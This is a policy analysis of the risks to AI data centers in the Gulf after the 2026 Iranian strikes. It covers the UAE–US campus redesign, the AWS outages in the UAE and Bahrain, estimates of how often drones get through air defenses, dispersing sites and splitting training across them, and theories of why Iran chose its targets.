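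Winter-Levy's opponents sometimes respond to a stronger position than his. Soliman (2026), in *Iranian Attacks Need Not Change the Gulf’s AI Ambitions*, describes the critics' solution as moving AI workloads from the Gulf to safer places, but Winter-Levy's proposal would leave many of those workloads where they are.

The two Carnegie texts don't specify the size of the cap, which would determine how much the Gulf could build. If the world has 100 GW of AI data centers in 2030, a 2 percent cap would leave room for Stargate UAE but not for the rest of the campus. A 5 percent cap would fit the whole campus but leave nothing for Saudi Arabia or Qatar.

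The government would also have to set the limit itself. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy warned of a "race to the bottom" in which every developer feels pressure to use cheap Gulf energy and money because its rivals do. A company that thought training in Abu Dhabi was too risky might do it anyway to avoid falling behind.

The weak form of the case, which would keep training out of the Gulf but allow inference, fits the evidence better. Only inference gains from being near users in South Asia, and only inference can easily move elsewhere if a site goes down. But this restriction would be hard to enforce, because the same chips can often do both jobs and someone would have to check which one they are doing.

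### Concentration at home

Keeping frontier compute in the United States could worsen the risk of concentrating too much of it in one place. The country already had almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI computing clusters in May 2025. One campus in New Carlisle, Indiana, which Amazon runs for the AI company Anthropic, appears to have more computing power than all of Europe's major publicly reported AI data centers combined. Experts told Axios that American sites could also be vulnerable to physical strikes and cyberattacks, and that the Pentagon and other security agencies had little spare capacity to replace what they lost (*Data centers emerge as targets in warfare's AI era*, 2026).

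American sites are spread over a continent and out of reach of Iran's drones, but there may not be enough of them. Power is short, local opposition is growing, and Bloomberg found that developers had delayed or canceled nearly half of the 12 GW planned for 2026, according to The New Republic's *Bombs and Porn Are Bad Reasons to Build More Data Centers*. Joe Dominguez, who runs the American power company Constellation, told Axios that before the war people had seen the Middle East as the fallback if the United States couldn't build enough. He now doubted that anyone would insure a $20 billion facility there against a $5,000 drone. Constellation sells electricity to American customers, so it stands to gain if the data centers are built in the United States.

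In 2025, Winter-Levy and Phillips-Robins called worries about American energy "overblown" and blamed much of the trouble on regulation. By June 2026, they and Tawil thought the physical constraints were "too binding" for the United States to build the world's AI infrastructure alone. They now want a loose coalition of democracies to share the work, using Canada's hydroelectric power, northern Europe's renewable energy and cool climate, and Australia's sun. Spreading out the sites would limit the damage from any single attack and leave voters in each country with fewer data centers to put up with.

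Phillips-Robins and colleagues add that the Gulf might struggle to make up the shortage. The Gulf countries generated just over 800 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2023, and 100 GW of data centers running constantly would use about 876 a year. This is a good reason not to rely on the Gulf for everything, but few people propose that. The 8–10 GW that the three states plan would use about 70 to 88 terawatt-hours a year, or 9 to 11 percent of what the region generated in 2023.

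Data centers in allied countries would also face threats. Kahn reports that Winter-Levy called the March strikes "a harbinger of what's to come" and said such attacks wouldn't be limited to the Middle East. Winter-Levy has also raised the possibility of Russian sabotage against data centers in Europe. Finland and Norway, two of the four countries that he and Phillips-Robins suggested in 2025 as more reliable sources of energy, share borders with Russia. Their main advantage over the UAE is that they belong to NATO, so an open attack on either would risk war with the whole alliance, but membership is much less useful against a saboteur nobody can identify.

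In June 2026, the allied countries of Australia, Italy and South Korea had no major AI chip clusters publicly known to be operating. For the next few years, most of the compute that companies keep out of the Gulf would therefore probably be built in the United States, adding to the concentration that the coalition is supposed to reduce.

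## The case for building in the Gulf on different terms

Some officials and analysts accept that Iran can hit data centers but still want compute built in the Gulf. They would change how developers lay out and protect the sites, and what Washington and the host governments owe each other. The physical changes are further along than the political ones. The UAE has started to redraw the plans for its largest project.

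### The redesign of the UAE–US AI Campus

Reuters reported on September 11, 2026, in an article carried by The Straits Times, that the UAE was quietly revising the 5 GW project. The original plan put the campus on a single 10-square-mile site in Abu Dhabi. The new plan would probably be a network of data centers across the country. Emirati officials began the review soon after Iran started firing at Gulf states that host American forces.

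Reuters had six sources, including a US official, a Western diplomat and industry executives, and named none of them. They didn't all describe every change, and some changes were firmer than others:

| Change | Sources who described it | How firm it was |
|---|---|---|
| Spread the later phases across the country | Four | Likely |
| Build some facilities underground | Four | Under consideration |
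| Put the most sensitive data, such as the military's, inside mountains | Two | Under consideration |
| Add drone and missile interceptors and electronic jamming | Three | Already going into the redesign |
| Use blast-resistant concrete and add backup power and cooling | One | Likely |
| Continue the first phase, with some protection from air attack | Two | Expected |

Spreading out the sites limits how much Iran can destroy in one attack. If developers divided the later 4 GW among eight sites of 500 MW, for example, destroying one would remove a tenth of the full 5 GW. But air defenses would then have more places to cover.

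The UAE is mostly flat desert, so the mountain sites would have to be in the north and northeast, in the emirates of Ras Al Khaimah and Fujairah. Both are closer to Iran than the city of Abu Dhabi is, so the sites would rely on rock rather than distance for protection. Operators in the United States, China and Europe already run data centers in old mines, Cold War bunkers and caves. A frontier cluster would be harder to bury than a store of government records because it gives off far more heat and would need large cooling equipment on the surface.

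The first phase would benefit least from the new layout. Reuters uses "first phase" to mean Stargate UAE, the first 1 GW. Two people confirmed that its site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, outside the city of Abu Dhabi. The base hosts American troops, and Iran has targeted it during the war. The part of the project likely to hold frontier compute first would therefore stay in one place, close to a military target. However, a photo caption in Nagraj's December article uses "first phase" for the 200 MW that G42 has just finished. If Emirati officials also use the term that way, they could still move the other 800 MW.

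A scattered network would also suit inference better than training. Abu Dhabi and Fujairah are about 200 kilometers apart, so a signal takes at least a millisecond to travel between them by fiber. Users would never notice that delay, but it is about a thousand times as long as a signal takes to cross a large building, and it could slow a training run. Developers can train a model across several sites, but they need very fast links and methods that send less data between sites. Dispersal could therefore discourage the largest training runs without a ban, which is close to what Sam Winter-Levy wants to achieve through rules.

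The strength of this effect depends on the size of each site, which Reuters did not report. At the ratio of chips to power that Epoch AI projects for the first two buildings, a 500 MW site would hold the equivalent of more than 600,000 H100 chips. A developer could do a great deal of training there without using a second site.

### Whether the new plan is final

G42 told Reuters that work on the campus was progressing as planned and that the project's specifics were "subject to continuous review" to meet the standards expected of critical infrastructure. G42 neither confirmed nor denied the redesign. The first phase could be going as planned even if officials had moved all the later phases.

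OpenAI said it was making "good progress" with the UAE, but Reuters couldn't establish how close the authorities were to a final masterplan, or how much the changes would add to the cost and the schedule. At Stargate UAE's price of $30 billion per gigawatt, the later 4 GW would cost about $120 billion, so each 1 percent added for protection would cost about $1.2 billion.

No public confirmation or denial seems to have followed by early December. *UAE infrastructure moves underground* (Warner, 2026) relied on Reuters for the campus, but it also reported that Paul Griffiths, who runs Dubai's airports, had told the Financial Times that the city's new main airport might include underground facilities. In late October, EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* (2026) still described a 5 GW campus in Abu Dhabi. That is weak evidence against the redesign, since the outlet may have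 repeated the original announcement. The most likely reading is that officials were seriously planning a dispersed project by September but had not committed to a particular layout.

### Proposals for making the Gulf more resilient

Daniel Benaim of the Middle East Institute, who oversaw Arabian Peninsula affairs at the State Department under Joe Biden, told Reuters that hardening critical infrastructure was "vitally necessary". He called the war an "economic earthquake" for states that had long marketed themselves as safe havens, and he expects all of them to look for ways to lower the risk and reassure foreign partners and investors.

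Sebastian Sons of the German think tank CARPO thinks the UAE has invested too much in AI to turn back, according to DW's *How the Iran war has disrupted Abu Dhabi's AI strategy* (2026). He wants governments to protect data centers as they protect oil refineries and desalination plants. But protection for energy plants has not been very reliable. Drones hit Saudi oil plants in 2019, and in this war Iranian strikes halted gas liquefaction at Ras Laffan in Qatar.

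The most detailed proposal comes from Atalan, in *The Gulf’s AI Strategy Needs Resiliency*, an analysis for the Arab Gulf States Institute (AGSI). Yasir Atalan, who also works at CSIS, expects the war to delay and spread out Gulf AI projects but not to end them. He wants Gulf governments to do three things:

- Put AI campuses, cloud data centers, cable landing stations and the power systems that serve them into a single legal class of critical infrastructure. Operators would then have to meet security standards, report incidents and prepare emergency plans.
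- Agree to back each other up, so that data centers in Saudi Arabia or Qatar could take over services if an attack disabled those in the UAE. They would rehearse this together, and also buy backup capacity in the United States, India, Singapore, Turkey and parts of Europe.
- Protect the sites with several layers of defense against drones, hardened power and cooling, better fire suppression and safer cable routes, and coordinate all of it with the air force and other air defense authorities.

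The first proposal is inexpensive and would fix a gap, because the substations and cables that a campus relies on may belong to someone else. A single set of rules for the whole chain would require somebody to check its weakest part.

Backup within the Gulf is less convincing. Marks noted in the first days of the war that Iran had targeted every Gulf country except Oman, so the backup sites would face the same threat at the same time. The region also has little spare capacity, since the UAE alone runs about four-fifths as much data center capacity as the other five Gulf monarchies combined. Neighbors could probably keep a country's banks and government services running after an attack on a few buildings, but they couldn't replace all of that country's data center capacity.

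Backing up data overseas avoids both problems but conflicts with Gulf laws, which have required companies to keep certain data inside the country so that governments can control it. According to an Atlantic Council analysis, these rules concentrated the risk by gathering banking, government and consumer services into a handful of buildings.

One way around this might be the "digital embassy". Mona Yacoubian and Samuel Zabin, writing for CSIS, describe Emirati and Saudi proposals that would let a foreign government or company keep data in the Gulf under its own country's laws. A Gulf state could ask for the same treatment abroad and store copies of its records in Europe or India under its own law.

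Mohammed Soliman, who argued in May for continuing to build, has moved toward this position. In July, he rejected the idea that there is no playbook for building AI infrastructure in contested territory, and pointed to how Ukraine protected its digital infrastructure from Russia. Ukraine's example supports Atalan's overseas backups more than it supports a fortified campus. Around the time of the 2022 invasion, the Ukrainian government changed its rules and moved copies of important state records to cloud servers abroad. A training cluster can't be backed up in the same way, because its value lies in the chips, which can't be copied as easily as data.

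G42 was already looking for more capacity overseas. Nagraj (2026), in *UAE's G42 signs pacts to explore AI infrastructure in Greece*, reported an agreement in October, during a visit to Athens by Abu Dhabi's crown prince. Such early agreements often fail. DW reports that a planned $1 billion data center in Kenya, part of the UAE's program to build compute abroad, fell through in May.

### Farsakh's argument about alignment

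Joseph Farsakh's essay for CSIS deals with the political terms. He writes that for decades Gulf states invested in the United States and relied on it for security, assuming that alignment with Washington would protect them. By early 2026, Saudi Arabia, Qatar and the UAE had committed roughly $2.5 trillion to technology investments linked to the United States. Then the United States went to war without meaningfully consulting them, and Iran retaliated against their territory. Farsakh reports that advisers in Gulf royal courts now ask whether alignment made their countries safer or turned them into targets.

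His evidence is that the UAE went furthest, signing the Abraham Accords, which established diplomatic relations with Israel, and working closely with Israeli intelligence. Saudi Arabia, Qatar and Kuwait kept more distance, and Iran attacked them less fiercely. Farsakh also writes that AWS servers were hosting Gulf banks and public services while also processing targeting data for American military operations, even though Gulf governments had wanted control over their data. Responsible Statecraft's *Why Gulf data centers became deliberate targets in Iran War* makes the harsher charge that Washington turned the choice of American data centers into a loyalty test and then used the centers for military purposes.

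Farsakh predicts that Gulf states will keep building and investing in AI while seeking more autonomy, though he doesn't expect them to break with the United States. He offers Qatar and Kuwait as models because they trade with everyone and avoid the most explicit political and military commitments.

The complaint about consultation is stronger than the claim that distance from Washington brings safety. With so few countries to compare, it's hard to separate the effect of alignment from that of geography or the number of American targets in each country. Farsakh's own figures also weaken his case for Qatar and Kuwait as models. He cites a Goldman Sachs projection that a long war could shrink their economies by as much as 14 percent each, compared with about 5 percent for the UAE and 3 percent for Saudi Arabia. Their distance from Washington may have spared them some missiles, but it could not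 keep the Strait of Hormuz open for their exports.

By early December, events supported half of his prediction, as construction continued in the UAE and Saudi Arabia. The evidence for the other half, greater autonomy, is mixed. By May, Xi Jinping had received Abu Dhabi's crown prince in Beijing, and Chatham House's *China will benefit from the Iran war, regardless of any deal* (2026) argued that the war had sped up changes in Gulf strategic thinking. But in early May the UAE's ambassador in Washington was still promising that his country would deepen its commitment to American technology.

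### Autonomy against American conditions

Atalan expects the terms to move in the opposite direction from the one Farsakh describes. In an April article for Foreign Policy, he wrote that protection was becoming "inseparable from access", and that future AI deals would come with security guarantees, defense cooperation and tighter political conditions. Gulf governments want more say over the data centers on their soil, but the United States also wants more control over how the chips there are used. In late 2025, Washington attached strict security and reporting requirements to the chips it approved for G42 and Humain.

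A September opinion article in The National (2026), an Emirati newspaper, argues that balancing the United States and China is harder in AI than in trade. Gulf states could buy security from the United States and sell oil to China with little conflict between the two relationships. AI is part of both the economy and the security system, so pressure to choose a side can come as a technical condition, such as a cybersecurity standard or a ban on certain platforms. A government can change suppliers fairly easily, but replacing a cloud system after years of investment is much harder. The article defines autonomy as keeping one's choices when partners disagree, and by that definition an Emirati campus full of American chips offers very little autonomy.

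The physical changes could make the conflict worse. Interceptors need early warning and a steady supply of replacements, and the same article concedes that no other outside power can match what the United States provides. A better-defended campus would therefore tie the UAE more closely to Washington. At the mountain sites, outside monitoring would be harder. Yacoubian and Zabin warn that governments could use chips meant for civilian work to start military programs, so American officials will want to know what is running in a bunker built for the Emirati armed forces.

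Farsakh doesn't say what a better bargain would contain, but Washington's and the Gulf governments' demands are partly compatible. A Gulf government could accept reporting on how it uses American chips and ask for a matching commitment about how the American military uses data centers in the Gulf. A right to be consulted before each operation would be hard to get, because commanders rarely share their plans with a government that might object or leak them. Washington could more easily agree to keep its military computing out of buildings that serve Gulf banks and hospitals. That would address much of Farsakh's complaint without burdening the Pentagon much, provided it had enough capacity elsewhere.

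## What the strikes on data centers did, and whether a campus can be defended

The strikes on AWS are the best evidence of what drones do to a data center, because AWS (2026) posted notices on its public status page as its sites failed. Those sites ran ordinary cloud services, so they are an imperfect guide to a campus full of AI chips. But a campus would depend on similar power and cooling equipment and on the same national air defenses.

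### How the strikes unfolded

AWS groups its data centers into regions. Each region has at least three availability zones, which are separate sites with their own power and network connections. AWS opened a region in Bahrain in 2019 and one in the UAE in 2022, according to *AWS 'Unable To Restore' Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026). Each has three zones.

AWS's notices date the first strike to March 1, though some accounts put it on February 28, the day the war began. At about 4:30 p.m. UAE time, what AWS called "objects" struck a data center in one zone and started a fire. The next morning AWS reported trouble in a Bahrain zone and, three minutes later, in a second UAE zone. It first mentioned drones about 36 hours after the fire. *Three Amazon facilities impacted by drone strikes* (w.media, 2026) called this a significant departure from its earlier wording. AWS then said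 that drones had directly struck two of its UAE sites and that another had struck near a site in Bahrain.

The locations are less certain. The Stack put the first UAE zone in Dubai, while Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers* put the damaged UAE sites in Abu Dhabi. AWS's notices identify the zones only by code name.

The drone explosions damaged the structures and the power supply. In the first building, firefighters shut off both the main power and the backup generators, and AWS had to wait for permission to turn the power back on. At some sites, water from fire suppression damaged more equipment. AWS hasn't published how much of the loss came from each cause.

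| Date (2026) | UAE region | Bahrain region |
|---|---|---|
| March 1 | First zone catches fire and loses power | Running normally |
| March 2 | Second zone loses power | First zone loses power |
| April | Some workloads still running | Second zone fails and the region goes offline |
| April 30 | AWS expects repairs to take several months | AWS expects repairs to take several months |
| July 21 | – | Iran claims a cruise missile strike, unconfirmed |
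| September 15 | AWS gives up on restoring the first zone's data | AWS gives up on restoring data held only in the region |
| November 13 | Still disrupted | Still disrupted |

### Why the other zones couldn't take over

When AWS opened its UAE region, it said the zones were far enough apart to reduce the risk of one event affecting the whole region, and close enough for one to take over quickly from another. The zones have to be within 100 kilometers of each other, according to Briefly's *War in Iran Damages Multiple AWS Data Centers, Challenging Multi-AZ Assumptions*. A signal can travel that distance and back in about a millisecond, so a bank's database can wait for a second zone to store a payment before confirming it.

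Having three separate zones works well against accidents. If each zone had a 1 percent chance of failing in a given week, and the failures were unrelated, two or more would fail in the same week only about 0.03 percent of the time. In a war the failures are related, because the same enemy chooses the targets. Spacing the zones 100 kilometers apart also adds little protection against drones with enough range to cross the Gulf.

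According to AWS's notices, the two UAE zones failed about 17 hours apart, so the region had that long to cope with the first loss before the second. Patrick Christian of the research firm TeleGeography, however, describes the strikes as simultaneous in *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* (2026).

The AWS region coped fairly well at first. AWS said that S3, its main storage service, kept operating normally and that customers who ran their applications across several zones were unaffected. Other customers had trouble because the software that assigns network addresses produced errors across the whole region, and they couldn't move an address from a dead machine to a new one. AWS took about 13 hours to fix that problem. Meanwhile, customers crowded into the surviving zones, and some types of machine became hard to get (webhosting.today, 2026).

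The second zone failed four hours after the fix. Customers could then no longer start new machines anywhere in the region, even though the third zone still had power. AWS had designed S3 to survive the loss of only one zone, so with two down, many attempts to store or retrieve data failed.

Systems of this kind commonly keep three copies of a record and accept a change only when two copies agree, because a copy cut off from the others could otherwise end up with different data. With only one zone left, there is no majority to accept changes. The web page and command-line tools that customers use to manage their machines also broke while AWS was telling customers to restore their systems elsewhere.

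Customers with backups in another region did much better. EnterpriseAM, a business news publisher, reports that the ride-hailing company Careem, the delivery service Talabat and several financial apps came back online after moving to AWS regions in Europe, the United States and Asia. EnterpriseAM's own website had also been on AWS, and its staff had to restore missing data by hand from their own systems. Christian adds that Gulf data laws left some banks, hospitals and government agencies waiting for the local sites to recover.

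For this purpose, an AI campus behind a single fence is like one AWS zone, because its buildings are much closer together than AWS's zones were and may share a substation, a fire service and control software.

### What AWS could not restore

AWS's estimate of the repair time grew from at least a day on March 2 to several months on April 30. By then a second Bahrain zone had failed, which Atalan attributes to another strike in April. AWS said in March that the UAE's third zone was operating normally, but its September notice lists that zone as affected. AWS hasn't explained what happened there.

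On September 15, AWS acknowledged that it could not recover data held only in the first UAE zone or only in the Bahrain region (Markovic, 2026, *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery*). AWS said most customers had already moved to other regions.

Arab News' *Amazon says unable to reactivate UAE, Bahrain data centers* (2026), an AFP news agency report, described this as Amazon being unable to restart the sites themselves. AWS's wording was narrower. The company gave up on customers' data and the resources they had been using, but said it was replacing the damaged infrastructure in the UAE and remained committed to Bahrain. New equipment could therefore still go into the same buildings.

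AWS began advising customers to move their data out in the first days of March. Tom's Hardware, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported in September that AWS was now giving this advice, but the news that month was that customers who hadn't followed it and had no copies elsewhere had permanently lost their data.

On November 13, AWS's status page still listed more than a hundred services in the UAE as disrupted, including Bedrock, which runs AI models for customers. AWS has promised another update on Bahrain in early 2027 but has given no date for restoring either region. By early December 2026, the outage had lasted nine months. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that an outage would cost a 100 MW AI site nearly $200 million a month, or about $1.8 billion over nine months. That is almost half of what Epoch AI expects each 100 MW of Stargate UAE's first phase to cost.

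On July 21, Iran's Revolutionary Guards claimed to have destroyed Amazon's central data infrastructure in Bahrain with several cruise missiles, in retaliation for an American strike on an unfinished nuclear power plant. TechSpot's *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain* (2026) found no independent evidence for this, and neither Amazon nor American or Bahraini officials confirmed it. Amazon's Bahrain cloud region had been offline since April, so its outage is not evidence for or against the claim. AWS's September notice on Bahrain mentions damage in March and April but none in July. Some later articles report the missile strike as fact, though it remains unconfirmed.

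### How many drones get through

Soliman calls the defense of AI data centers "eminently feasible". His evidence is a count of Iranian launches through May 6:

| | Launched | Impacts | Share that got through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ballistic missiles | 2,201 | 150 | 6.8% |
| Drones | 5,208 | 253 | 4.9% |

Soliman gives no source for these figures and doesn't list the countries they cover. They probably cover the Gulf states that Iran attacked, since he uses them to judge the Gulf's defenses. But he also describes them as Iran's launches over the course of the war, which could include missiles aimed at Israel. It would be a mistake to treat them as the record of the UAE or any other single country.

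He also counts every missile or drone without an impact as an interception. Some presumably crashed or missed on their own, so the true interception rate was probably a little lower. The count ends two months before heavy fighting resumed in July.

A defense that stops 95 percent of drones is still likely to let at least one through in a large attack. If each drone has a chance *p* of getting through, the chance that at least one of *n* drones does is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. When *p* is 5 percent, the chance of at least one hit is 64 percent if 20 drones are aimed at one site and 92 percent if 50 are.

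| Chance that each drone gets through | 20 drones | 50 drones | 100 drones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 64% | 92% | 99% |
| 2% | 33% | 64% | 87% |
| 1% | 18% | 39% | 63% |

An attack by 50 drones is realistic. If Iran launched nearly all of the 5,208 drones before the April ceasefire, it averaged about 130 a day, so 50 is less than half a day's launches. To keep the chance of any hit below 10 percent, the defenders would have to stop about 99.8 percent of the drones.

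The calculation makes three assumptions that may be wrong:

- It treats each drone's fate as independent. In practice, a failed radar would let many through together, and a good day for the defenders would stop nearly all of them. For the same average, that makes an attack with no hits more likely, but also one with many.
- It applies an average to one site. A campus near a well-defended air base might do better than the average, and an isolated one might do worse. Some of the 253 drones that got through may also have missed whatever they were aimed at.
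- It assumes that the defenses work as well against the fiftieth drone as against the first. If they can engage only 30 at once, or run out of ammunition, the rest have a much better chance.

A campus could also keep running after a hit. A drone that disabled one of Stargate UAE's 100 MW buildings would take out a tenth of the planned gigawatt, provided the other buildings had separate power and cooling. If the campus could keep working after two hits, an attacker would need at least three to stop it. Under the same assumptions, 20 drones would have about an 8 percent chance of landing at least three hits, and 50 would have a 46 percent chance.

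The AWS strikes suggest that damage may not stay within one building, because firefighters may have to cut power to far more equipment than the drone hit. A developer's choices about wiring and fire walls could therefore matter as much as raising the interception rate by a few percentage points.

### What a defense would cost

Public estimates usually put the price of an Iranian Shahed attack drone at $20,000 to $50,000. The American Patriot system's interceptor for ballistic missiles costs about $4 million, so shooting down a drone with one would cost roughly 80 to 200 times as much as the drone itself.

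That ratio is terrible for a country trying to protect everything, but it can make sense for a single campus. Fifty drones cost at most $2.5 million, and fifty Patriot interceptors cost about $200 million. Soliman estimates that a gigawatt of compute costs $30–50 billion, so the interceptors would cost less than 1 percent of that. They would also cost about as much as a single 100 MW site earns in a month, so they would be well worth buying if they saved that site from a nine-month outage.

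The harder problem is getting enough of these interceptors. Lockheed Martin made roughly 600 in 2025, and many countries want them. Firing one at each of the 2,201 ballistic missiles in Soliman's count would have used more than three years of production at that rate. A Gulf state that also fires them at drones could run out, even if it has the money to buy more. It needs guns, jamming and cheap interceptor drones like those Ukraine uses, and has to save its best missiles for threats that nothing else can stop.

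### Spreading out the sites

How much the UAE would gain by dispersing the later phases of its campus depends partly on how Iran aims its drones. If Iran sends 50 drones against a gigawatt of compute on a single site, the chance of a hit is 92 percent, as calculated above. If the gigawatt is split evenly among five sites and Iran sends ten drones to each, every site has a 40 percent chance of a hit. On average the drones would hit two of the five sites, and they would have about a 1 percent chance of hitting all five. Iran could instead send all 50 to one site and would probably hit it, but the other four sites, with four-fifths of the chips, would be untouched.

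These benefits depend on each site being able to run without the others. AWS's third UAE zone had power and undamaged machines but couldn't take over from the other two. Five AI sites that shared a control system or had no spare capacity could fail in much the same way. The sites would also need separate grid connections.

Inference can meet these conditions fairly easily, because any site with a copy of the weights can answer any request. If the five sites normally run at 80 percent of capacity, any four can carry the whole load when the fifth fails. The operator pays for a quarter more chips than it needs on an ordinary day, and has to protect five copies of the weights from theft.

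### Why training is harder to split

Large models are usually trained on many groups of chips, each holding a copy of the model and working on different data. At each step, every group calculates how it would change the weights. The groups then average these changes, and none can start the next step until the average is ready, so one slow link delays them all.

Training a model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, produces about 2 terabytes of changes at every step. Sending that from one site to another at a terabit per second takes about 16 seconds, so the transfers would take more than 18 days over 100,000 steps. Developers can avoid some of this delay by sending data while the chips are still calculating, or pay for much faster links. Such links are routine inside a building, but between cities somebody has to lay or lease the fiber.

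Splitting such a run across five sites does little to prevent interruptions, even with perfect links, because the sites have to work in step and a hit on any of them stops the run. With ten drones aimed at each site, the chance of an interruption is 92 percent, the same as with all 50 aimed at a single site. Splitting does help with recovery, because the operator can load the last saved copy and continue on the surviving chips.

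However, training across several sites has become more practical. Google trained the largest version of its first Gemini model across multiple data centers in 2023, synchronizing them over its own fast network. In November 2025, Microsoft announced that it had linked AI sites in Wisconsin and Atlanta so that they could work on the same training jobs. Those sites are about 1,000 kilometers apart, five times the distance from Abu Dhabi to Fujairah.

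Another approach is to communicate less often. In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind introduced DiLoCo, a method in which each site trains alone for hundreds of steps before exchanging its accumulated changes with the others. In experiments with eight groups of chips, it produced a model as good as one trained in the usual way, with 500 times less communication. In the example above, that would cut the transfers from 18 days to less than an hour. The method also kept working when some of the chips became unavailable during the run, which would help an operator under attack. The models in those experiments had at most 400 million weights, thousands of times fewer than a trillion. In 2024 the company Prime Intellect used a related method to train a model with 10 billion weights on computers across three continents, but that is still much smaller than frontier models.

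Dispersal in the UAE would therefore make frontier training more expensive and awkward, but not impossible. A developer with enough fiber could probably run a large job across several Emirati sites with today's methods. As those methods improve, dispersal will probably become a weaker substitute for a formal ban on frontier training in the Gulf.

A trained model is much easier to protect than the chips. A saved copy of a trillion-weight model, with the extra numbers needed to resume training, takes up perhaps 16 terabytes. A developer could send that abroad in about 20 minutes over a link of 100 gigabits per second. A strike would then destroy chips and any training progress since the last copy, but not the model. AWS's customers in Bahrain lost data because the only copies were in the region that failed, which a developer with a frontier model should be able to avoid.

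### Hardening and burial

Atalan wants stronger power and cooling systems, and Soliman also suggests putting banks of earth around the buildings and clearing nearby terrain that could hide an incoming weapon.

The damage in March suggests starting with fire walls between halls and switches that let firefighters cut power to one hall without affecting the rest. These would have directly addressed the problem at AWS's first site. Gas suppression systems could put out small fires without soaking the machines, though they would work poorly if an explosion had opened the room to the air. Spare transformers and chillers, stored off-site, would shorten repairs that can otherwise take years. These are all conventional measures that would also be useful in an ordinary fire.

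Concrete protects better against drones than against missiles. A Shahed drone usually carries about 50 kilograms of explosive, and a thick wall or an outer screen that sets it off early can protect what is behind. A ballistic missile can carry ten times as much and arrives much faster. Ukraine has put concrete and gabions (wire cages filled with stone) around its transformers. These have protected many transformers from fragments and drones, but not from every direct missile hit. Cooling equipment is hard to enclose because it has to release heat into the air.

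Burying a data center protects the chips, but an attacker can still shut them down by striking the cooling equipment or power lines, which remain exposed. A 500 MW site inside a mountain would have to move about 500 MW of heat outside.

Burial would still help the owner a great deal, because chips make up most of the cost of an AI data center and a chiller costs far less to replace than a hall full of GPUs. It would turn a possible total loss into a long outage, so it suits military records and other data that a government can't risk losing better than it suits a service that has to answer requests every minute. Digging also takes time, which is a serious drawback when AI chips become outdated in a few years.

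### Air defenses for a campus

Soliman writes that Gulf states could defend data centers against air attack by giving each large campus its own defenses or by relying on national systems that also protect cities and military bases. He thinks the national approach could cost more, because a whole country is harder to defend than a few points, and that it could fail if the system isn't extensive enough. He also asks whether a 50 MW site deserves the same protection as a 5 GW cluster.

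Local defenses could substantially reduce the risk of a hit. If they stopped four out of every five drones that got past the national system, each drone's chance of hitting the site would fall from 5 percent to 1 percent, and the chance of at least one hit in an attack by 50 drones would fall from 92 percent to 39 percent. Guns and jammers near the site would suit this task because Shaheds are slow. But a reduction this large requires the local and national defenses to fail for different reasons. If a drone flies too low for the national radars to detect, local guns that rely on those radars for warning will add much less protection.

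Defending against ballistic missiles takes larger systems. A Patriot battery with its missiles costs about $1 billion. If the UAE divided the later 4 GW of its campus among eight sites, as in the earlier example, a battery for each would cost about $8 billion in total. That is 4 to 7 percent of the $120–200 billion that 4 GW would cost by Soliman's estimate. Abu Dhabi could afford that, but it would have to get eight batteries and trained crews while other governments in the region wanted them too. It would need fewer new batteries if existing ones covered some of the sites, or if it kept the 4 GW on a single campus.

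A successful interception can also cause damage. Atalan notes that debris from one in Dubai lightly damaged a building belonging to Oracle, a partner in Stargate UAE. Fragments that would only scratch an office wall could puncture cooling pipes on a data center's roof, so defenders have to stop a drone well before it reaches the campus.

Soliman's claim that defense is feasible is right about keeping most of a campus running through most attacks, but not about guaranteeing that no drone ever hits it. Keeping most of a campus running may be enough for a bank that can switch to Frankfurt, but it may not be enough for a developer whose only large cluster is in Abu Dhabi, since a few unlucky hits could delay its work by months.

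### Undersea cables

A campus can survive an attack intact and still lose its connection to users if undersea cables are cut. Air defenses cannot protect cables on the seabed, and a ship can cut one by dragging its anchor, often without leaving clear proof of intent.

The UAE's east coast, at Fujairah, is outside the Strait of Hormuz, so traffic from Abu Dhabi can cross the country by land and join cables to India there. Bahrain, Qatar and Kuwait have no coast outside the strait, so they need either the cables through Hormuz or land routes across their neighbors. All four countries have more trouble reaching Europe, because most of that traffic goes through the Red Sea, where the crisis in Bab al-Mandab now threatens the cables and the ships that repair them. A repair ship has to stay over the break for days, and few owners will send one into a war zone, so a cut that would take a couple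 of weeks to fix in peacetime can last for months.

The effect on inference depends on the type of traffic. Text needs very little capacity. Sending 50 tokens (short pieces of words) a second to each of a million people takes only 1.6 gigabits per second before overhead, at about four bytes per token. That is well under a thousandth of what a modern cable can carry, so one surviving cable could serve them all. But if that cable took a longer route, the added delay would reduce the Gulf's latency advantage. Video and large files would run short of capacity much sooner.

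A training run inside one campus could continue with every undersea cable cut, as long as the data was already there. The developer could not send saved copies of the model abroad, which would matter most if a strike followed. The cuts would be more disruptive to a run split between the Gulf and another continent. With a method like DiLoCo, each site could keep training alone for a while, but the copies of the model would drift apart, and the developer would eventually have to pause the run or drop the Gulf site.

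## Why data centers became targets

Iran may have attacked the AWS data centers because of where they were, who owned them or what customers ran on them. Each explanation calls for a different remedy. If the reason was location, developers should build elsewhere. If it was American ownership, a Gulf state could put its sites under non-American ownership. If it was military use, operators could keep military work out of buildings that serve civilians.

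### What Iran has said

After the March strikes, Iranian state television said the Revolutionary Guards had attacked "to identify the role of these centres" in supporting enemy military and intelligence work. Klaudia Klonowska and Michael Schmitt quote the broadcast in Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers* and find it unclear how bombing the centers would reveal their role. The Intercept (2026) describes the aim as highlighting the sites' role, which makes more sense, so the word "identify" may come from translation. According to the legal site Lawfare, Iran also argued that the US military used the sites for intelligence analysis and war simulations.

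Iran's target lists, however, suggest that it chose sites more for who owned them than for how they were used. Ten days after the first strikes, Tasnim, a news agency with ties to the Guards, published a list of what it called "enemy technology infrastructure", Euronews (2026) reported. The list covered 29 sites in Bahrain, Israel, Qatar and the UAE, belonging to Amazon, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Nvidia, Oracle and Palantir. The sites included offices and research hubs as well as data centers, according to All Israel News' *Iran names Google, Amazon, Microsoft as targets in widening regional conflict*. A sales office is unlikely to process intelligence, so Iran probably didn't choose every site by what its computers were doing. SMEX, a digital rights group in Beirut, reports that Tasnim's warning was aimed at companies that had supplied technology to the Israeli military, reasoning that would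 make everything those companies own a target.
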